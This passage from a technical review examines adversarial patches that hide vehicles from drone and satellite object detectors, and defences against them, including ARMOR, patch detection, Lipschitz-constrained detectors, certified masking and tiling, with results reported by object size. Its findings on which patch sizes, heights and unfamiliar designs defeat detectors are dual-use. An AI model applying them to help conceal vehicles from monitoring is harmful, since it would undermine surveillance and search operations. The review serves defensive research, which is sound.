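The researchers also pasted smaller versions of the YOLOv8 pattern. The table gives YOLOv8's mAP, sorted by the pattern's width in pixels to separate the effect of height from that of pixel count.

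| Pattern width in pixels | 50 m | 70 m | 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.7 | – | – |
| 40 | 34.7 | 10.0 | – |
| 30 | 84.2 | 39.9 | 74.5 |
| 20 | – | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| 10 | – | – | 98.4 |

In each row, the pattern's pixel count stays constant while the vehicles shrink. Between 50 and 70 m, the smaller vehicles were much easier to hide, as the toy model predicts for a patch of fixed pixel size. At 90 m this advantage disappeared, and it is unclear why.

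Patterns 20 pixels wide or less had almost no effect. At 90 m, a 20-pixel pattern covers about the same share of a vehicle as a 36-pixel pattern does at 50 m. Judging by the results for 30 and 40 pixels, the 36-pixel pattern would probably have had a considerable effect, so the share covered does not predict the outcome on its own. If YOLOv8 ran at its usual input width of 640 pixels, the 20-pixel pattern was less than 7 pixels wide when the detector processed it. The 1 m pattern seen from 100 m would be smaller still.

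This limit may not be fundamental, because the researchers resized one pattern instead of computing a new one for each size. Du and colleagues' roof sheet worked well on the street, though it would measure about 8 × 6 pixels at COWC's 15 cm per pixel. But the two experiments used different detectors, and Du and colleagues had prepared the sheet for that exact scene.

*ComplicitSplat* (2025) simulated a camouflaged car seen from a much lower range of heights, 12 to 30 m, and found no steady trend with height. Averaged over several detectors, AP fell by 85 per cent at 12 m, 55 per cent at 20 m, 86 per cent at 24 m and 57 per cent at 30 m. A car covers many pixels at such short distances, so fine detail is less likely to be the limiting factor.

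Whether smaller objects are easier to hide with a printed pattern therefore depends on why they are small. A distant car is probably harder to hide than a near one with the same sheet on its roof, because the sheet covers the same share of the car with fewer pixels. *EVD4UAV* supports this most directly, and the printed tests from 60 and 120 m are consistent with it. A distant car may still go undetected, but often because the detector would have missed it without the sheet.

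A physically small object is probably easier to hide than a large one at the same distance. A sheet 3 m wide spans a fifth of a 15 m aircraft but only a tenth of a 30 m one. In Adhikari and colleagues' experiment, the same pattern left an AP of 5.6 when it spanned a fifth of the aircraft and about 70 when it spanned a tenth. Part of that difference comes from covering more of the aircraft, and nobody seems to have tested this idea with printed sheets on aircraft of different sizes.

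### Detecting the patch itself

Even if a pattern hides a vehicle from the detector, it may draw attention to the place where the vehicle stands. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, tested how easily a second detector can find the patterns. Van Etten first took ten existing patterns, including some from Adhikari and colleagues, pasted them into satellite images and trained a detector on them. It found them almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999. (F1 combines precision and recall at one confidence threshold and runs from 0 to 1.)

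Van Etten then made 24 new patterns for buses, cars, trucks and vans in VisDrone, most of them partly transparent to make them less conspicuous. Each pattern was scaled to cover 12 to 30 per cent of the area of the vehicle it was pasted onto. On average, the patterns lowered the vehicle detector's F1 from 0.55 to 0.38. A patch detector trained on ten of the 24 patterns found the patterns with an average F1 of 0.68, so they were easier to find than unaltered vehicles. Larger and more opaque patterns hid vehicles better but were also easier to detect.

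These patterns were often small. The median box in VisDrone is 34 pixels wide, and a square pattern covering 12 to 30 per cent of a box that size is about 12 to 19 pixels wide. A detector can evidently find something this small if it looks distinctive enough, so having fewer pixels does not necessarily mean a weak detection.

The patch detector largely failed to detect two black-and-white patterns, with F1 scores of 0.13 and 0.12, and these patterns lowered the vehicle detector's F1 to 0.25 and 0.38. Van Etten suspects that the two patterns looked too different from the ten used in training. An attacker might therefore evade both detectors with an unfamiliar pattern, at least until the defender adds similar examples to the training set.

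The experiment had no random patterns for comparison, so some of the vehicle detector's losses may come from the patterns covering the vehicles. It also tested the patch detector only on pasted patterns, which keep their colours and contrast. A printed pattern that loses most of its detail at a distance would be harder to recognize, though it would probably also hide the car less well.

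## Protecting the detection of small objects from the air

An operator can retrain the detector, clean up the image before detection, or change how the drone collects images. Few tests of these defences report results by object size, so it is often unclear whether they protect the smallest objects.

### Training on attacked images

The most common defence is adversarial training. At each step, the trainer computes a perturbation that raises the detector's loss on an image, then adjusts the detector to lower its loss on the altered image. The detector learns to withstand that kind of attack but not necessarily others, which is why Winter and colleagues trained on a mixture of attacks.

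Adversarial training seems to reduce clean AP most for small objects, judging by Li, Chen and Hu's experiments. It also needs plenty of data, and an operator who watches one road may have only a few hundred labelled images. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial training of an aerial detector on so few images was unstable and gave poor results in every test.

Their own method, also called ARMOR, needs no attacks during training. It has three phases:

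1. Fine-tune the detector on ordinary images from the site.
2. Continue with images in which everything outside the labelled boxes is black and a patch of random colours covers the middle of each car.
3. Add the unmasked images back and train on the mixture.

The black background discourages the detector from relying on the surroundings, and the random patches train it to recognize cars with something on their roofs. After the second phase, the detector tended to report anything that wasn't black, and its AP on clean images was only 0.64. The third phase brought AP back to 1.00.

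The main test used YOLOv3 and images of the street from Du and colleagues' experiment, 780 for training and 63 for testing. A second test used 541 drone images of a crowded car park. The table gives the detector's average confidence in the cars. The attacker computed the "known patch" on the detector under test and the "transfer patch" on that detector as it was before any fine-tuning.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | ARMOR |
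|---|---|---|---|
| Street, no patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Street, transfer patch | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Street, known patch | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Car park, no patch | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Car park, transfer patch | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Car park, known patch | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Street, printed transfer patch | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Moving model cars, no patch | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
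| Moving model cars, printed transfer patch | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

With a printed patch on the roof of a real car, ARMOR's average confidence stayed well above the usual threshold of 0.5, while the other two detectors fell below it. ARMOR also worked on YOLOv11n, a 5 MB detector small enough for a drone. After ordinary fine-tuning, the transfer patch lowered that detector's confidence from 0.66 to 0.55. With ARMOR, confidence was 0.68 under the same patch. When Wang and colleagues varied the attack on the street detector to find its weak points, the strongest version lowered ARMOR's confidence to 0.48, so a determined attacker could still hide many cars.

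The difference between the methods looks larger when measured by confidence than by AP. Under the known patch on the street, ordinary fine-tuning kept an AP of 0.95 and ARMOR 0.97. The ordinary detector still ranked nearly all the cars above everything else in the images, but gave them confidences below the reporting threshold. Lowering that threshold might therefore have recovered most of the cars on this street without extra training. It is hard to say from 63 images whether that would work at a busier site.

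### What masking the background may cost

Wang and colleagues don't report results by object size. Their street images have a scale of roughly 15 cm per pixel, so a car is about 30 × 12 pixels. That is small by the COCO definition but nine times the area of the 10 × 4 pixel car seen from 200 m.

Masking could have much larger benefits and drawbacks for the tinier car. In a receptive field 71 pixels wide, the 30 × 12 car fills 7 per cent and the 10 × 4 car less than 1 per cent, so in the second phase the detector would learn the tiny car from an almost entirely black field. That should remove much of an attacker's influence through the background. ARMOR did well against patches laid around the car, with an average confidence of 0.78, compared with 0.21 to 0.66 for the other defences. But people and networks need context most when recognizing tiny objects, and a detector trained to ignore the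 road may have too little information to recognize the car.

In the test with palm-sized model cars, motion blur changed how the cars looked, and ARMOR's confidence without a patch was 0.65, compared with 0.95 after ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect that their detector depends more on the object's own features, which blur alters. Distance also removes visible features, so the detector might also be less confident about cars that look tiny from the air.

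ARMOR's third phase shows the detector real backgrounds again, which may limit the damage from masking. Leaving a strip of road visible around each box might limit it further. Saha and colleagues' milder approach, which penalized sensitivity to regions outside the box, barely reduced YOLOv2's performance on clean photographs. Running ARMOR on VisDrone with and without the masking phase, and reporting recall by object size, would show whether masking helps or hurts the detection of tiny objects.

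### Removing or recognizing the patch

Another approach is to repair the image before the detector receives it. Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024), in *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, pasted ordinary textures, such as weaves and stripes, over parts of vehicles in VisDrone images and trained a small network to restore the vehicles. Because the network never trains on adversarial patterns, the operator can change the detector without retraining the network.

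Pathak and colleagues tested seven detectors with patches covering 20 per cent of each vehicle's box. The patches hid 84 per cent of the vehicles that the detectors had found, and restoring the images with the network reduced this to 59 per cent. A plain grey patch of the same size hid 53 per cent without any defence. The network therefore seems to remove most of the harm done by the pattern itself, but it cannot reliably recover what the patch covers. The network added only about 4 per cent to the processing time. A test with printed patches on 1:50 toy cars also worked, but the paper shows only an example image from it.

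They designed the network for small objects, replacing its coarsest grid with a finer one. But they removed every object that covered less than 0.1 per cent of the image, which in a 640 × 640 image is about 410 pixels, or roughly a 20 × 20 square, so the results leave out the distant cars in VisDrone. Cars that small are probably harder to restore, since a patch on a 10 × 4 pixel car leaves only about 30 pixels from which to guess the rest.

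The attacker in this test knew the detector but did not design the patch to get past the restoring network. Wang and colleagues ran that kind of test on several other defences, including PAD, which looks for patches by their statistics, and SHIELD, which compresses the image to destroy fine patterns. Average confidence fell to between 0.14 and 0.30. In one example, PAD found and masked only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car with the masked patch.

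A detector can also learn to report patches as a separate class. Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani (2025), in *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation*, did this with Ad_YOLO+, a version of YOLOv5 trained on COCO photographs and on VisDrone images with patches covering 30 per cent of each bounding box. On attacked images, it reached an AP of 71 for the targets and 85 for the patches, while an undefended YOLOv5 scored 9 on the targets. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the defence, because Ad_YOLO+ is built on the largest version of YOLOv5 and the undefended detector was a small one.

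In simulated flights, Ad_YOLO+ kept track of a car despite the patch. It processed 18 frames a second on a desktop graphics card, so it may be too slow for a light drone. Its accuracy dropped sharply when the patch covered half the box. It also failed to detect some patches computed on other image collections, much as Van Etten's patch detector missed two unfamiliar designs. Gu and colleagues call the robustness "provable", but they measured it on test images and gave no procedure for ruling out other attacks.

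Ad_YOLO+ has a less obvious weakness on tiny objects. To make the training images, Gu and colleagues first ran an ordinary detector and pasted patches onto whatever it found. People and cars too small for that detector to find never got a patch, so Ad_YOLO+ had no patched examples of them to learn from.

### Denoising

Perturbations spread over the whole image require a different kind of repair. In *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a simple network to compress and reconstruct clean images, hoping it would discard anything unusual. They tested it on 999 COCO photographs containing vehicles, to which they added a wavy artificial texture.

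| Images | mAP, ten IoU limits | IoU limit of 0.5 | IoU limit of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 28.9 | 48.6 | 30.0 |
| With texture | 16.4 | 27.8 | 16.8 |
| With texture, denoised | 17.0 | 30.8 | 16.0 |

Denoising recovered a little of the loss at the lenient limit but increased it at the strict one. Song and colleagues attribute this to lost detail, which blurs the edges a detector needs to place a box exactly. Small objects are the most vulnerable to this blurring because their boxes tolerate the least error and their detail is only a few pixels wide. However, the results aren't split by object size, and the network was very simple. The texture also wasn't computed from the detector's gradients, so this tests noise removal more than defence against an attacker.

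### Limiting how fast the output can change

Instead of cleaning the image, a designer can build the detector so that a slight change in its input cannot change its output much. A network g has a Lipschitz constant of L if, for every image x and perturbation δ,

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

where the double bars stand for L2 size. When layers follow one another, their constants multiply, so holding each layer's constant at 1 holds the whole network's constant at 1. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, applied this to the one-stage detector SSD and later to FCOS. They left the final layers that predict box positions unconstrained, and so offer no guarantee about the detections, only better results in tests.

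The toy detector shows why such a limit could be hard on small objects. Adding an object of n pixels with contrast m to an empty road is a change of L2 size m√n. If the score for the empty road is zero, the score for the object can be at most

L · m√n

With m = 0.2, this is 3.2L for the 16 × 16 object and 25.6L for the 128 × 128 one. The limit that prevents an attacker from erasing a small object with a tiny change also prevents the detector's confidence in that object from becoming very high.

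Lébé and colleagues tested their detectors on KITTI's driving scenes and on LARD, a collection of simulated views from aircraft approaching a runway. LARD is more relevant here because its images usually contain one very small runway. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the attacks have an L2 budget of 1.

| Dataset and detector | Clean | Attack on class scores | Vanishing attack |
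|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 32.7 |
| KITTI, constrained SSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 75.9 |
| LARD, SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 16.0 |
| LARD, constrained SSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 47.7 |
| LARD, FCOS | 96.5 | 16.0 | 5.2 |
| LARD, constrained FCOS | 88.8 | 67.1 | 82.4 |

The constraint clearly helped on the small runways in LARD, and with SSD it barely lowered the score on clean images. But it protected the runways less than it protected the objects in KITTI. The vanishing attack halved the constrained SSD's score on LARD and lowered it by 1 per cent on KITTI. A fixed L2 budget should affect small objects more, but the two datasets differ in so many other ways that size may not be the reason.

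Finding one runway is also much easier than finding dozens of cars. On PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes, the constraint lowered clean mAP from 78.7 to 56.6, so accuracy could drop considerably on a crowded dataset such as VisDrone. The method doubles training time but does not slow detection, which suits a drone. It also combines well with adversarial training. On VOC, a less tightly constrained version trained on attacked images scored up to 15 points higher than an ordinary SSD trained the same way, when both were tested on attacks not used in training.

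### Why guarantees against patches run out

All of these results depend on which attacks the researchers tried. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed on a given object. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) offers such a proof against a single patch of any shape and position.

ObjectSeeker divides the image with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines. For each line, it runs the detector twice, blacking out a different side each time, which makes 120 runs in addition to the one on the full image. Wherever the patch is, some of these masks cover it completely, so the attacker cannot influence what the detector finds in the rest of the image. If the detector finds the object there, a final step removes duplicate boxes but provably keeps at least one on the object. This guarantee is modest, because a box counts if it touches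 any part of the object.

For a YOLO-type detector, the table gives the share of objects with a guarantee against a square patch covering 1 per cent of the image. DetectorGuard, the earlier certified defence, uses a robust image classifier to look for objects the detector may have missed, and raises an alarm if it finds one.

| Position of the patch | COCO, DetectorGuard | COCO, ObjectSeeker | VOC, DetectorGuard | VOC, ObjectSeeker |
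|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 13.7% | 44.6% | 32.7% | 61.9% |
| Close to the object | 8.0% | 31.8% | 25.1% | 49.8% |
| On the object | 3.0% | 18.1% | 12.0% | 21.5% |

Both defences lower AP on clean images by only about 1 point. The guarantees are much weaker when the patch may lie on the object, and object size is a large part of the reason. Xiang and colleagues counted 47.2 per cent of COCO objects and 9.7 per cent of VOC objects as smaller than the patch. Unless such an object is long and thin, the patch can cover it completely, leaving nothing for even a better algorithm to detect.

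In a 640 × 640 image, a patch covering 1 per cent of the area is 64 × 64 pixels, four times the area of the largest object that counts as small. For nearly all objects in AI-TOD-v2 and most in VisDrone, detection could not be guaranteed if a patch of that size were placed on the object.

But a patch of that size is an implausible threat from the ground. In the example of the drone at 100 m, each pixel of the shrunken image covers 23 cm, so the patch would be about 15 m wide. A 2 m sheet on a car roof would be about 9 pixels wide. Stating the patch size in metres would make guarantees for aerial images more meaningful. It would not necessarily make them much stronger, because the 2 m sheet still spans the full width of the car and nearly half its length.

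Small objects can also lose the guarantee when the patch lies beside them. With 30 lines across 640 pixels, there is a line about every 21 pixels. A 10 × 4 pixel car can fit between two lines, and if the edge of a large patch next to it falls in the same gap, every mask that covers the patch also covers the car. More lines would help, but each extra pair, one vertical and one horizontal, requires four more runs of the detector.

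ObjectSeeker already requires a lot of computation. Xiang and colleagues reached 25 frames a second on VOC images with eight graphics cards and other optimizations. If an operator cut a 5,472 × 3,648 image into 54 tiles and ran ObjectSeeker on each, the detector would run more than 6,500 times. The standard version also assumes one patch per image, but several cars in a car park could each carry one.

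Guarantees against changes to the whole image are no easier to obtain. Lébé and colleagues describe a method that certifies both class and box position by running the detector on about 2,000 noisy copies of the image for each result.

### Flying lower and keeping full resolution

Operators can also fly lower to give the detector more pixels per object. Descending from 100 m to 50 m enlarges the example car from about 19 × 8 pixels to 38 × 16 after the image is shrunk. However, each image from the example camera then covers about 75 × 50 m of ground instead of 150 × 100 m, so a survey takes four times as many images.

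Flying lower should make small objects easier to detect and reduce the effect of random noise. But it may make an adversarial pattern on a vehicle's roof more effective, because the camera also records the pattern in more detail. In *EVD4UAV*, patterns were least effective from the greatest height. Without a pattern, the detectors found almost every vehicle from all three heights, so an operator would have gained nothing by descending. Descending may still be worthwhile when the detector can barely find a car from the greater height.

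Keeping the image at full resolution instead of reducing it to 640 pixels has a similar effect without changing the flight, and it likewise preserves the detail of a pattern on the roof. The full image has about 49 times as many pixels as a 640 × 640 one, so it takes correspondingly more computing time and memory.

If the attacker alters the image file instead, higher resolution gives them more pixel values to change. But the extra pixels in a full-resolution drone image also contain new detail, unlike the copied pixels in the CIFAR-10 experiment, and that detail should help the detector. It is unclear whether the attacker or the detector gains more.

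### Cutting the image into tiles

Tiling feeds an image to the detector one piece at a time, at full resolution. *Slicing Aided Hyper Inference and Fine-tuning for Small Object Detection* (2022) presents the best-known method, SAHI, which runs the detector on overlapping tiles and merges the results. On VisDrone and xView, a satellite dataset, tiling alone raised AP by up to 6.8 per cent. Training on tiles as well added a further 14.5 per cent for small objects, the figure Ye and Kyrkou cite. Memory use stays constant, but computing time grows in proportion to the number of tiles.

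Tiling isn't always worth the time. *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?* (2026) compares it with running detectors at a higher resolution and reports that tiling is worthwhile on the large aerial images of DOTA. The results depend heavily on how the method merges detections from different tiles, since one car may appear in several tiles.

In its tile, the car photographed from 100 m covers about 11,000 pixels instead of 150, and an attacker who alters the file can change all of them. In the toy model, the extra pixels make no difference under an L∞ budget, but they help the attacker if a real detector's evidence grows more slowly than the number of pixels. The surroundings should matter less, because the car now fills most or all of a fine cell's receptive field.

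Tile borders also limit a perturbation's reach, so a patch in the corner of the full image cannot affect the detection of a car in another tile. ObjectSeeker's masks work for much the same reason. Where two tiles overlap, the attacker has to hide a car in both, because one detection is enough to find it. But the overlap helps an attacker who wants to create a false car, since it needs to appear in only one tile.

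These are predictions based on how tiling works. Tests that attack the same detector with and without tiling are hard to find, although they would be simple to run. *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?* also describes faster variants in which a small detector first picks out regions likely to contain objects, and the main detector skips the rest. This gives an attacker another target, because if the small detector misses a car, the main one may never receive that part of the image.

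### Combining frames and adding sensors

A drone usually films an object for many frames, so a detector that misses a car in one may find it in the next. If an attack had an independent 80 per cent chance of hiding the car in each frame, the car would stay hidden for five frames in a row only 33 per cent of the time. Ye and Kyrkou describe lightweight methods that combine frames and cope better with motion blur and brief obstructions.

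Averaging several frames removes random noise but not a pattern printed on a car, because the pattern appears in every frame. Detection failures therefore tend to occur together across frames. Combining frames also requires aligning them, which is harder for small objects. A car at 50 km/h moves its own length in a third of a second, so simply averaging the images would smear it.

Researchers have attacked systems that use several frames, and combining frames can make an error last longer. Besides the false velocities found in driving scenes, *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* describes Ad²Attack, which alters the image while a drone's tracker resamples the area around its target. The tracker then loses the target in the following frames.

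A second sensor can help if the same attack doesn't work on both. An infrared camera records heat, so a pattern of printed colours may barely show up in its images. In van Lier and colleagues' experiment, the perturbation computed for visible light did little harm to infrared detection, but the one computed for infrared did more harm to visible-light detection. They attacked each detector separately and did not test a system that combines the two.

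The rule for combining the sensors determines which attacks the system stops. If the system reports a car only when both sensors detect one, an attacker can hide a car by fooling either sensor. If one detection is enough, the attacker has to fool both sensors to hide a car, but only one to make the system report a car that isn't there. A search team would normally prefer to accept a single detection, while a system that triggers automatic action might need both sensors to agree.

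The extra sensor adds weight, cost and power use, and infrared cameras usually have lower resolution, so small objects cover even fewer pixels. Ye and Kyrkou also list alignment errors among the main difficulties of combining sensors. An error of four pixels hardly matters for a large truck, but for a tiny car it can mean that the boxes from the two sensors don't overlap at all. For several drones, they consider it more practical to combine finished detections than raw images, because wireless links are limited. A second drone provides another viewpoint, but both drones can still see a pattern on a roof.

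### Consequences for different users

Traffic monitoring depends on counts, so missed, falsely detected and mislabelled vehicles matter more than misplaced boxes. Ye and Kyrkou propose converting drone detections into the signals that traffic-light controllers now receive from sensors in the road. If that happens, falsely detected cars could affect the lights. Fixed cameras are the easiest targets for printed patterns, because an attacker can photograph the site beforehand, as Du and colleagues did. ARMOR suits this case well, because the operator can also collect training images at the site.

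In search and rescue, missing a person is by far the worst error. A false alarm only requires someone to check the image, so a low confidence threshold and a lenient IoU limit make sense. From 100 m, a person half a metre across is about 18 pixels wide in the original image but only 2 after the image is shrunk, which is a strong reason to use tiling. Few people would want to sabotage a search, so noise, blur and haze are bigger threats than adversarial perturbations. A defence that lowers recall for people who appear tiny in clean images would probably do more harm than good.

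Satellite analysts can't make objects appear larger by flying lower. A car in their images is too small to show a printed pattern, and a plain cover would hide it as well as a pattern would. Changes to the image file are a more plausible adversarial threat, though they require access to the storage or processing systems. A digital signature added when the image is received would reveal later changes, whatever the size of the objects. Signing each frame on a drone would also stop whole-image attacks on its data link, but signatures don't protect against patterns on the ground.

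All three groups need results by object size to decide whether a defence is worth using. Suppose that a defence lowers recall by c points on clean images and raises it by g points under attack. It improves average recall only if the share of images under attack is greater than

c ÷ (c + g)

If the defence lowers recall on clean images of large vehicles by 1 percentage point and raises it on attacked images by 30, it improves average recall once more than about 3 per cent of images are under attack. If it lowers clean recall on tiny vehicles by 10 points and raises attacked recall by 5, more than two thirds of the images would have to be under attack before it helped. These numbers are invented, but a single overall score could hide such a difference. To make this calculation for a particular camera and height, an operator would need developers to publish clean and attacked recall for each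 object size, along with the image resolution and the number of objects.
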